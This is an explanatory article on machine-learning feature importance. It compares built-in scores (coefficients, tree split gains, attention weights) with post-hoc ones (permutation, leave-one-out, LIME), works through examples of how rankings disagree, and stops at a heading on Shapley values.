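# Feature importance as explanation: how built-in and post-hoc rankings are obtained and how far they agree

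## What feature importance is and the two ways of getting it

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. In a lender's model, the features might be the fields of an application form, and the prediction might be the probability of default. In a model that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative ones, each word of the review is a feature. Many models combine too many fitted numbers for anyone to follow how they produce a prediction. The most common substitute for following the calculation is feature importance, which gives each feature a number for how much it mattered. Sorting the features by this number gives a ranking, and people usually take the top few entries as the explanation.

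Feature importance is a narrow kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes dividing a prediction among its features from explanation in the wider sense, which also includes similar past cases, rules, and statements of what would have changed the outcome. It also distinguishes this task from causal analysis. A high score for income reflects the model's arithmetic, and we need further assumptions to conclude anything about what a rise in income would do.

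A Yelp review of a burrito restaurant shows how much feature importance can depend on the method used to measure it. The reviewer likes the place, finds the ingredients fresh, warns about the hot sauce and mentions that there are few seats. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, ran the review through four models they had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The two older types were a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up one weight per word, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The two neural networks were an LSTM with attention, which reads the words in sequence, and BERT, a larger language model. For each model they listed the ten most important words twice, once from numbers inside the model and once from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case and uses its coefficients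 as importance scores. The table shows the words in each list alphabetically.

| Model | Top ten from inside the model | Top ten from LIME | Words in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | always, can, even, favorite, fresh, park, prepared, quick, sauce, seating | always, and, be, dinner, even, favorite, fresh, quick, the, you | 5 |
| XGBoost | always, and, at, can, even, favorite, fresh, is, quick, to | always, and, at, can, even, favorite, fresh, quick, to, you | 9 |
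| LSTM with attention | always, be, enough, favorite, fresh, ingredients, me, prepared, quick, relatively | always, and, cause, dinner, favorite, fresh, ingredients, places, quick, typically | 5 |
| BERT | the full stop, dinner, enough, i, ingredients, me, places, quick, relatively, typically | and, cause, enough, favorite, fresh, hot, limited, one, to, watch | 1 |

No word appears in all eight lists, though "fresh", "favorite" and "quick" each appear in seven. XGBoost's two lists differ by one word, while BERT's share only "enough". All four models classified more than 88 percent of unseen Yelp reviews correctly, so poor accuracy does not explain the differences. This is only one review, but Lai and colleagues also found wide variation when they compared such lists over three collections of texts.

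### Built-in and post-hoc scores

The first column of words shows built-in importance, a score taken from quantities already in the model. For the SVM, Lai and colleagues used the size of each word's coefficient. For XGBoost, they used the average reduction in training loss from tree splits on the word. For the two neural networks, they used the attention weight, which is the share given to a word's vector when the network averages the word vectors.

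Post-hoc importance comes from a separate procedure run on the model after training. LIME is one example. Another is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. A third is permutation importance, which measures the loss in accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives a recipe that covers many of these procedures: draw a sample of data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. The recipe needs no access to the model's internals, so an analyst can switch models and keep the same method. Coefficients can't be used this way if the new model has none.

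Researchers disagree about whether built-in or post-hoc explanations deserve more trust. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One holds that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, because the explanation is then part of the model and not an approximation of it. The other holds that black boxes can be explained after the fact, though with difficulty. That view suits current practice, since most companies use off-the-shelf models built for accuracy. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Attention weights, for example, do enter the model's computation, but in an LSTM they apply to internal vectors that already mix in information from other words, so the weight at the position of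 "fresh" need not measure the importance of the word "fresh".

The debate is mostly about kinds of model, whereas "built-in" and "post-hoc" here describe kinds of score, and the two distinctions do not correspond. An XGBoost model with a thousand trees has built-in scores even though it is not transparent. An analyst can also compute permutation importance, a post-hoc score, for a small, readable decision tree, as Molnar's older chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* notes.

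The line between built-in and post-hoc is blurred even for scores. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and computing it means working backwards through the network's weights. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless class gradients as post-hoc, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) does the same with all methods that pass backwards through a network, because they are a second technique applied to a fitted model solely to interpret it. TreeSHAP similarly runs after training but depends entirely on the model's internals. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) devised it in *Explainable AI for Trees* to compute SHAP values exactly by following the branches of the trees, whereas general-purpose versions query the model many times and introduce some sampling noise.

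Sources differ on how to classify other scores. Lai and colleagues call XGBoost's loss reduction built-in, while *Methods Overview* classifies the closely related Gini importance of random forests (the reduction in class mixing from a feature's splits) as post-hoc. According to the same chapter, the two categories can overlap for a linear model, because a feature's Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, can be calculated from the feature's coefficient. It equals the coefficient times the feature's value, minus the average of that product over the data.

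A workable rule is that a score is built-in if its numbers already exist once the model has been fitted and has made its prediction. Coefficients, split gains and attention weights are built-in, even if someone still has to add or average them. Gradients and TreeSHAP values are post-hoc because they require a further computation whose only purpose is explanation. The rule does not measure quality, but it helps show where choices were made, since a post-hoc score reflects decisions by whoever ran the procedure as well as those that went into the model.

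### One case or all of them, with or without a sign

A feature's importance score is local if it applies to one prediction and global if it applies to the model over a whole dataset. LIME is local because it computes new scores for each review. The SVM's coefficient for "fresh" is global because it is the same in every review. The SVM's list in the table is local only because Lai and colleagues ranked just the words that occur in this review.

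Analysts can build a global ranking by averaging local scores, but this loses some detail. Lundberg and colleagues studied a mortality dataset of 14,407 people and used local scores to find risk factors that have a large effect on a few people. Averaging over everyone pushes such a factor down the ranking, even though it may be the main influence on the model's predictions for those few.

Some scores also have a sign, which shows the direction in which a feature pushed the prediction. In the burrito review, for example, "limited" might count against a positive verdict and "fresh" in favour. Coefficients and SHAP values have signs, but split gains and ordinary attention weights do not, so comparing the two kinds requires dropping the signs first, as Lai and colleagues did by ranking on absolute size. When scores are averaged over many cases, it matters whether the signs are dropped before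 or after averaging. If a feature adds 0.3 to the prediction for half the cases and subtracts 0.3 for the other half, its mean signed score is zero and its mean absolute score is 0.3. A global ranking by the size of the mean signed score would put this feature last, while a ranking by mean absolute score could put it near the top.

### Faithful and plausible

Most readers of the table will find "fresh" and "favorite" sensible and think the full stop in BERT's list is a mistake. They are judging plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. BERT was the most accurate of the four models on this task, and it may use punctuation in a way that no human reader would. It is equally possible that its attention goes to the full stop while its prediction depends on other words,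 and the list alone cannot show which is true.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical example to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look meaningful, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human approval and better human performance as evidence of faithfulness. They suggest the worst case may be a judge who reads a persuasive but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

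Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the ranking with it. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Even a faithful ranking can be wrong about the data if the model fits the data poorly. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes descriptive accuracy, how well an interpretation captures what the model learned, from predictive accuracy, how well the model fits the data.

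### Who uses the rankings

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Feature importance was by far the most popular technique among those who had used explanations, and the usual reader was an engineer checking a model before release. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a similar pattern in a smaller survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 70.6 percent had used feature attribution, in 16 versions. About 53 percent wanted to debug a model and 59 percent to understand patterns in data; only 9 percent mentioned compliance with regulations. More than half had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29 percent cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small and probably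 favours people who like these tools, but it suggests that teams often choose a ranking method partly for convenience.

One data scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that a model with 60 features might work equally well with five. If two methods rank different features in the top five, a developer who relies on either ranking to simplify the model could remove a feature it needs.

People affected by a decision are in a weaker position, since the explanation may be all they ever see of the model. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. Official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which amounts to a legal demand for faithfulness. But the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* does not prescribe a single method for selecting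 the reasons from a credit score. It accepts comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants.

The choice of comparison group can change which factor shows the largest shortfall. Suppose a refused applicant earned 10 points for income and 20 for length of credit history. If people near the pass mark average 15 and 35, the applicant falls short by 5 points on income and 15 on credit history. If all applicants average 30 on both, the larger shortfall is in income, at 20 points against 10. When there are a dozen factors and the notice lists only about four, the choice could leave a factor out altogether.

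The EU's Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand which of their data were used in an automated decision and how. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which a feature ranking alone does not show.

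*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a decision can be explained after the fact in many admissible ways, so a provider whose interests conflict with those of the person affected can pick an explanation that is hard to contest. An auditor who sees a single ranking from a company that wants its decisions to stand cannot tell whether the company chose it from several.

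Scientists use a model's feature rankings to learn about the world. In genomics, importance scores can pick out regions of a sequence that deserve a laboratory experiment, which then catches the errors. Disagreement between methods is a bigger problem when no experiment follows. In an example from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a researcher fits a random forest that accounts for 90 percent of the variance in unseen data, then applies permutation importance and a second method that leaves out one feature at a time. The six most important features include humidity and the number of days since data collection began, but the two methods rank the six in different orders.

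### Two comparisons

The burrito table shows two kinds of disagreement. Each row compares different methods on the same model. The predictions are the same across the row, so any difference must come from the methods. Either one of them describes the model badly, or they measure different things under the same name. The LIME column compares different models using the same method. The SVM and XGBoost share seven of their ten words there, and the SVM and BERT share only three, but all the lists could be faithful because different models may well use different words. The built-in column is harder to interpret because a coefficient, a split gain and an attention weight are different quantities, so both the model and the method change from one row to the next.

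Two models can reach the same decision about a case even when their explanations rank the features differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) describes a defendant whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rate as high-risk. The most important feature is prior convictions for XGBoost, with 38 percent of the importance, and age for logistic regression, with 42 percent. These figures can both be correct because each describes a different model.

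Which comparison matters depends on the question. A borrower who was refused a loan wants to know only about the model the lender used. An auditor may need both comparisons, because the company chose the model as well as the method. A scientist who reports that humidity matters is making a claim about the data, and that claim has little support if an equally accurate model ranks the features differently.

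## Reading importance from coefficients and tree splits

For the burrito review, Lai and colleagues took one built-in importance score from each model. The SVM and XGBoost both contain other numbers that could serve equally well, and these can rank the same features differently.

### One linear model, three rankings

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the products. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the formula

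f = 0.5·x1 + 3·x2 − 1·x3

where x1 is annual income in thousands of euros, x2 is years in the current job and x3 is the number of recent credit applications. Across all applicants the three features average 40, 2 and 5. Their standard deviations, which measure how far applicants typically lie from the average, are 20, 1 and 4. One applicant earns €50,000, has spent two years in the job and has made one credit application, which gives a score of 25 + 6 − 1 = 30.

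| Score | x1 (income) | x2 (years in job) | x3 (applications) | Ranking by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | x2, x3, x1 |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | 10 | 3 | −4 | x1, x3, x2 |
| Coefficient × this applicant's value | 25 | 6 | −1 | x1, x2, x3 |

The first two rankings are exact opposites, although both come straight from the same fitted formula.

A raw coefficient is the change in the score when a feature rises by one unit, so it depends on the unit. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands of euros, its coefficient would be 5 instead of 0.5, and income would move from last place to first even though the predictions stayed the same. So ranking by raw coefficients makes sense only when the features share a unit, as word counts in a text do.

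Multiplying by the standard deviation removes the unit, but it makes the result depend on the dataset. Among applicants who all work in one profession, the standard deviation of income might be 5 instead of 20, and income would then score 2.5 and come last, even though the formula is the same. This scaling also gives low scores to rare features. If 1 percent of applicants have been bankrupt, a yes-or-no feature for bankruptcy has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Even with a coefficient of −20, it would score only about 2 and rank below everything in the table, though it would dominate the result for any applicant who had been bankrupt.

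Multiplying a feature's coefficient by the applicant's value gives a local score, which depends on what value of the feature counts as zero. The lender could record income as the difference from the €40,000 average and add 20 to the formula to keep its predictions the same. This applicant's income would then contribute 5 points instead of 25, and x2 would rank first with 6. For a linear model, Shapley values avoid this ambiguity by measuring every feature from its average.

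Which score to use depends on the question. An applicant who wants to know what another year in the job would add needs the raw coefficient, which is 3 points. A lender who wants to know what separates its applicants from one another needs the coefficients multiplied by the standard deviations. Someone who reports "the coefficients" as importance is answering only one of these questions, perhaps without realizing there was a choice.

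### How penalties change the coefficients

Training often includes a penalty on large coefficients, which tends to improve predictions when data are scarce. An L2 (ridge) penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients to the training loss, while an L1 (lasso) penalty adds a multiple of the sum of their absolute values.

Penalties have the simplest effects when the features are uncorrelated and the analyst has rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. The lender's coefficients are then 10, 3 and −4. An L2 penalty divides all of them by the same number, so a penalty strong enough to halve them gives 5, 1.5 and −2 and keeps the ranking. An L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from the size of each coefficient and stops at zero. Subtracting 3.5 leaves 6.5, 0 and −0.5, so x2, years in the job, drops out of the model. It may still be related to repayment, but it improved the fit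 by less than its coefficient would have added to the penalty.

A penalty can change the ranking if the features are not rescaled. If the training loss is half the mean squared error plus an L2 penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared coefficients, each uncorrelated feature's coefficient is multiplied by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the feature's standard deviation. With λ = 4, x1 keeps 99 percent of its coefficient, x3 keeps 80 percent and x2 keeps only 20 percent. The coefficients become 0.495, 0.6 and −0.8 respectively, so x3 overtakes x2 when each coefficient is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation. This happens only because x2, years in the job, varies over a narrow numerical range. Measured in months, it would have kept almost all of its coefficient. An analyst ranking coefficients from a penalised model should therefore rescale the features before training and report the strength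 of the penalty. When features are correlated, an L1 penalty may also keep one of two near-duplicates and drop the other.

### Features that receive weight without being related to the outcome

Even with careful scaling, a linear model's weights can't show whether a feature is related to the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. The first records a brain signal mixed with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best linear classifier has weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equally large, although the second sensor records nothing from the brain.

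Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, has no statistical relation to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to determine whether a reading is high. The model then gives weight to age, even though the disease is equally common at all ages.

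An uninformative feature can get a much larger weight than the informative one. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups differ in their average on x1 but not on x2. The correlation with the group label is 0.83 for x1 and 0.04 for x2. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and its weight on x2 is twice its weight on x1. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the weights for a general version of the two-sensor case. If the disturbance enters x1 with strength d1 and x2 with strength d2, the weight on x2 is −d1/d2 times the weight on x1. If the second sensor picks up the disturbance at a tenth of the strength, it therefore needs ten times the weight to cancel it.

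Part of this is due to units. Multiplying each weight in the two-group example by its feature's standard deviation gives about 1.8 for x1 and 0.8 for x2, which puts x1 first again. But x2 still scores more than two-fifths as high as x1, even though it has almost no relation to the group.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the weights with an activation pattern, the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is the pure brain signal. The second sensor does not vary with that signal, so its entry is zero. They tested the method on simulated brain recordings in which they knew where the signal was. The weights of an unpenalised model had a correlation of 0.44 with the true map. An L1 penalty raised the correlation to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached between 0.96 and 0.99. All the sets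 of weights had large values in a corner of the map that contained no signal. These false values were so stable across repetitions that they would have passed a significance test.

An L1 penalty limits the number of features the model uses, which can differ from the number related to the outcome, so sparse weights do not guarantee a sparse signal. Whitening, which transforms the features before training so that they are uncorrelated, does not reliably help either. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) applied different whitening methods to a two-feature example, and only one, based on partial regression, removed the suppressor's influence from the best classifier.

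The weights may still be right, because the model's output depends on x2 and a faithful score has to give x2 some credit. If the engineer removed x2 from the two-group model, the correlation between the model's output and the label would fall from 0.92 to 0.83. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that permutation importance also credits the suppressor, so replacing a built-in score with a post-hoc one may not change the result.

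The activation pattern instead describes the data. For an unpenalised least-squares model, it is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the outcome, which an analyst can compute without fitting any model. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know which brain tissue carries a function before cutting, with a brain-computer interface, which only has to read a patient's state accurately. The surgeon needs the pattern, while an engineer deciding which sensors the interface can do without needs something closer to the weights. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) more cautiously suggests that researchers interpret only a model's accuracy, not its weights.

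### Computing importance from a tree

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds €30,000, and makes one prediction for each final group, or leaf. The training algorithm starts with all the cases, tries every feature and every possible cut, and keeps the split that most reduces the loss (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*). It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. A tree has no coefficients, so impurity-based importance adds up the loss reductions from the splits on each feature.

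A common measure of impurity is the Gini index. With two classes it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases, so it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. In a set of ten cases with five positives, the index starts at 0.5. The tree first splits on feature A, which separates four of the positives from the other six cases. The group of four is pure, while the group of six includes one positive and has a Gini index of 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.278. Weighted by the group's share of the data, this leaves an impurity of 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167. Feature A's importance is the reduction, 0.5 − 0.167 = 0.333. The tree then splits the six cases on feature B, which isolates the last positive. Both resulting groups are pure, so feature B's importance is the remaining 0.167.

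Feature A's gain is twice feature B's. Split count, the number of times the tree uses a feature, is one for both. Cover, the number of cases that pass through a feature's splits, is ten for A and six for B.

The order of the splits also affects the importance scores. Suppose that B is positive only for the fifth positive case and that the tree splits on B first. That split reduces impurity by only 0.056, and the later split on A reduces it by the other 0.444. The finished tree sorts all ten cases as before, but A's importance is now eight times B's instead of twice. A single tree would split on A first, because A gives the larger initial reduction. In a random forest, which averages many trees, B can often come first, because each split is chosen from a random subset of the features that sometimes includes B but not A.

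XGBoost and LightGBM use boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. A feature's total gain is the reduction in training loss from the splits that use it, summed over all the trees. The early trees have the largest errors to remove, so the features they use tend to account for much of the total.

### What the software reports

The programs use the same names for different quantities. For XGBoost, the table follows the *Python API Reference*. For LightGBM, it follows the Python interface and the R function documented in *lgb.importance*.

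| Quantity | Name in XGBoost | Name in LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of splits on the feature | weight | split (Python), Frequency (R) |
| Average loss reduction per split | gain | – |
| Total loss reduction | total_gain | gain (Python), Gain (R) |
| Cases passing through the splits | cover (average), total_cover (total) | Cover (R) |

"Gain" is an average in XGBoost and a total in LightGBM, and this difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model splits once on bankruptcy, reducing the loss by 50, and a hundred times on income, reducing it by an average of 2. Average gain ranks bankruptcy first (50 against 2), while total gain ranks income first (200 against 50), as does split count. Average gain is useful for finding features that matter greatly in a few splits, but a feature can rank first because of a single split. For a global ranking, total gain is usually safer because it also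 reflects how often the model uses the feature.

Defaults also differ between tools. XGBoost's get_score function and LightGBM's Python interface return split counts by default, while ELI5, a separate tool for displaying explanations, shows average gain for XGBoost models. Two analysts who accept the defaults can therefore get different rankings from the same saved model. XGBoost also leaves out any feature it never used in a split, so comparing complete rankings requires adding those features back with a score of zero. For XGBoost's linear models, get_score returns normalised coefficients, but XGBoost (2026) has deprecated these models and will remove them in a future release.

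Researchers often don't explain why they chose a particular feature importance method. In *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 29 software-engineering studies that ranked features and found that only four gave a reason.

### The bias toward features with many possible splits

Tree-based importance scores can favor some types of features over others even when none is related to the outcome. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, generated 120 cases with a random yes-or-no outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 repetitions, the Gini importance of a standard random forest was much higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories,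 although a fair score would have treated all five alike.

The cause is the search for the best split. A feature with two categories allows only one split. Four unordered categories can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and ten categories in 511. A continuous feature with 120 distinct values allows 119 splits. The algorithm keeps the best result for each feature, and the best of 511 attempts usually looks better than a single attempt, even when every feature is noise.

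Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative. The outcome was positive with probability 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other, and the remaining features were still noise. Gini importance failed to single out the informative feature even though its relationship with the outcome was strong.

The bias affects the trees as well as the scores, because the forest splits on the noise features, and this made its predictions less accurate. With the strong relationship, the standard forest misclassified 40 percent of new cases, compared with 34 percent for a forest that chose its splits without the bias. Permutation importance was also affected. Its average for noise features was close to zero, as it should be, but it varied most for features with many categories, so such a feature could rank first in any one run. When the relationship was weaker, with probabilities of 0.4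 and 0.6, permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in only 41 percent of runs.

Larger datasets do not remove the bias. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, proved that when no feature is related to the outcome, continuous features collectively receive all the importance as the number of cases grows. The proof covers trees of limited depth in which every group the tree splits holds at least a fixed share of the data.

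They also worked out a case in which the features do matter. The outcome is Y = X + Z + ε, where X is continuous, Z takes two values and ε is random noise, all independent with variance 1. X and Z contribute equally to Y, so they should have equal importance. The tree splits on Z once, which removes Z's variance of 1, and cannot use it again. But it can keep splitting on X until every leaf is pure, which also fits the noise. The noise's variance is therefore credited to X along with X's own, so X gets two-thirds of the total importance and Z one-third. If the noise had a variance of 3, X's share would be four-fifths.

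This second result occurs because the algorithm measures the loss reduction on the same training cases it used to choose the split, so a split that only fits noise still adds to the feature's importance. The problem is worst in deep trees with small leaves, which random forests usually grow. Boosted trees are typically shallower, and in Li and Melikechi's simulations XGBoost ranked features better than an uncorrected random forest did.

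### How the corrections perform

Strobl and colleagues recommended conditional inference forests, which choose the feature for each split by a significance test that accounts for how many categories a feature has. They found that the trees must also train on subsamples in which no case appears twice. Ordinary random forests draw cases with replacement, and the duplicates exaggerate chance associations. With both changes, permutation importance detected the weaker signal in 73 percent of runs, up from 41 percent. The method is slower because every split requires a test.

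Other corrections keep the usual trees and change the scoring. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, introduced a corrected Gini importance that is unbiased with respect to the number of categories and almost as fast to compute as the original. Several methods recompute the impurity reductions on cases that the tree did not train on, which are available in a random forest because each tree leaves out about a third of the data. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, point out that the proofs for modified impurity scores of this kind show that noise features score zero on average, but not that features with a real effect will be found.

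Li and Melikechi's own remedy is to add a random number, at most 0.0001 in either direction, to each value of each categorical feature before training. This makes every value distinct, so all the features offer the same number of splits. They compared the methods on simulated data with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued features, where five of each kind mattered. The first column of results below gives the chance that a feature that matters outranks one that doesn't, for independent features with linear effects. The second gives the median rank of cancer stage, an established predictor of survival, among 425 features in the records of 306 bladder cancer patients.

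| Importance from | Chance of correct order (simulation) | Median rank of stage (cancer data) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random forest | 0.80 | 36 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 40.5 |
| Scoring on held-out cases | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Random forest with added noise | 0.94 | 1 |

The conditional inference forest did well in the simulation but was no better than the uncorrected forest on the cancer data, so a correction that works in one setting may fail in another. Adding noise did not help XGBoost in the simulation, where its figure fell from 0.86 to 0.84. Across 51 datasets, the added noise barely changed the prediction error of either kind of model.

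Adding noise gives the features equal opportunities to be chosen for splits, but the trees can still fit noise. In the example with X and Z, both shares become one-half, which is the right ratio, but the two features now divide the credit for the noise between them. The method also treats category codes as numbers. That suits features with two values or ordered levels, such as cancer stage, but postcodes have no natural order, so their ranking could depend on how the analyst numbered them.

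Adding a shuffled copy of every feature and retraining can reveal this bias in a tree-based ranking. Shuffling keeps a feature's values but breaks their link with the outcome, so copies that rank above real features are a warning. Li and Melikechi ran this check on a German credit dataset of 1,000 cases and 20 features, using a selection procedure meant to keep false discoveries to 10 percent. With standard random forest importance, the procedure selected an average of 6.7 of the 20 shuffled copies. It selected none when noise was added to the categorical features, and an average of 0.5 with XGBoost's importance.

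Newer scores are still biased toward features with many values. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes a pessimistic version of SHAP that lowers the scores of features whose importance is unstable. This version gives less credit to uninformative features with many values, though the paper does not claim that it removes the bias entirely.

The bias has little effect on some datasets. Sun, Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I*, ran 132 simulations of galaxies to find out which properties of the surrounding dark matter and gas determine a galaxy's size. They gave each of four properties three or four values and simulated nearly every combination, so the properties offered similar numbers of splits and were almost uncorrelated. A quadratic regression and a random forest both ranked the concentration of the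 dark matter first. Features in records that analysts did not design, such as loan applications, rarely have such similar numbers of splits and such low correlations.

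## Computing post-hoc importance

Most post-hoc methods remove a feature and record how the model's predictions or accuracy change. Because a fitted model cannot run with an input missing, these methods replace the feature's value with a substitute, called the reference. The lender's formula, for example, needs an income for every applicant, so removing income means substituting another income. The methods differ mainly in which reference they use and how many features they replace at once.

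### Permutation importance

Permutation importance takes its substitutes from the data. The analyst computes the model's average loss on a set of cases, shuffles the values of one feature among those cases, and computes the loss again:

importance of feature j = average loss with feature j shuffled − average loss on the original data

If shuffling changes the applicant's income from €50,000 to €20,000, their score falls from 30 to 15. Income ranks higher the more these changes worsen predictions across the dataset.

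The analyst chooses the loss, the cases and the number of shuffles. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, shuffling a feature can move many probabilities from 0.9 to 0.6 without raising the feature's importance, because the decisions stay the same. A loss computed from the probabilities would reflect the change. If the cases are the training data, a feature that only helped the model fit noise appears important, as happens with impurity importance. The original version for random forests avoided this by scoring each tree on cases it had not trained on. The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so analysts average several. With 20 features, 10 shuffles and 1,000 cases, the method needs 200,000 predictions but no retraining.

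Shuffling can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe a conditional version that draws each replacement from values that are likely given the applicant's other features. This keeps the combinations realistic, but the analyst needs a second model to describe how the features depend on one another.

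### Leave-one-out

A leave-one-out score is the change in a single prediction when one feature goes:

score of feature j = f(x) − f(x with feature j set to its reference)

This takes one prediction per feature and one for the original case. The main choice is the reference value. Setting the applicant's income to the average of €40,000 gives income a score of 30 − 25 = 5, while setting it to zero gives it a score of 25. For a text, the analyst can delete a word or replace it with a neutral token.

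Replacing one feature at a time can count the same effect twice. Suppose a lender's score is the smaller of two ratings, min(x1, x2), and an applicant has ratings of 1 and 3. Setting either rating to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each rating therefore gets a leave-one-out importance of 1, and the two add up to 2, although the applicant's score is only 1.

A global method with a similar name, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), retrains the model without the feature and measures the rise in loss, so scoring twenty features takes twenty more training runs. The result describes how much the modeller needs the feature, which can differ from how much the existing model uses it. If a dataset holds income twice, once in euros and once in dollars, dropping either column does not raise the loss, so both score zero even if the original model relies heavily on one of them.

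### LIME

LIME changes many features at once and summarises the results with a linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for texts and images. For a restaurant review, the procedure deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each shortened review, and fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output f from the words still present. It chooses g to minimise

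Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where z is a shortened review, x is the original and D is the distance between them. Reviews that keep most of their words therefore count for more. An L1 penalty first selects a fixed number of words, K, and an ordinary regression then gives their coefficients.

The user chooses K, the distance, the width σ and the number of samples. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about 10 minutes for a large image network. In one example, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's list for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism, so the classifier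 had learned a quirk of the collection.

Even turning coefficients into a ranking involves a choice. Goldwasser and Hooker mention multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, or ranking features by the order in which they enter the model as the L1 penalty decreases.

A word is either present or absent, but an income is not, so the default software for tables turns each number into a yes-or-no feature. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the steps:

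1. Divide each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data.
2. Create 5,000 artificial cases. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value from a bell curve fitted to that bin and cut off at its edges.
3. Run the model on every artificial case.
4. For each feature, record a 1 if the artificial case falls in the same bin as the case to explain, and a 0 otherwise.
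5. Fit a linear model to the predictions from these ones and zeros, giving a weight of exp(−k/(2ν²)) to an artificial case that differs in k bins.

The default width ν is √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. An artificial case that shares no bin with the applicant then still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for a case that shares every bin. The explanation is therefore less local than LIME's name suggests, and mostly compares the applicant's bins with the rest of the data's range.

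Two applicants in the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them very differently. Narrower bins reduce this problem. The kernel width ν matters too. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign.

### Shapley values and SHAP

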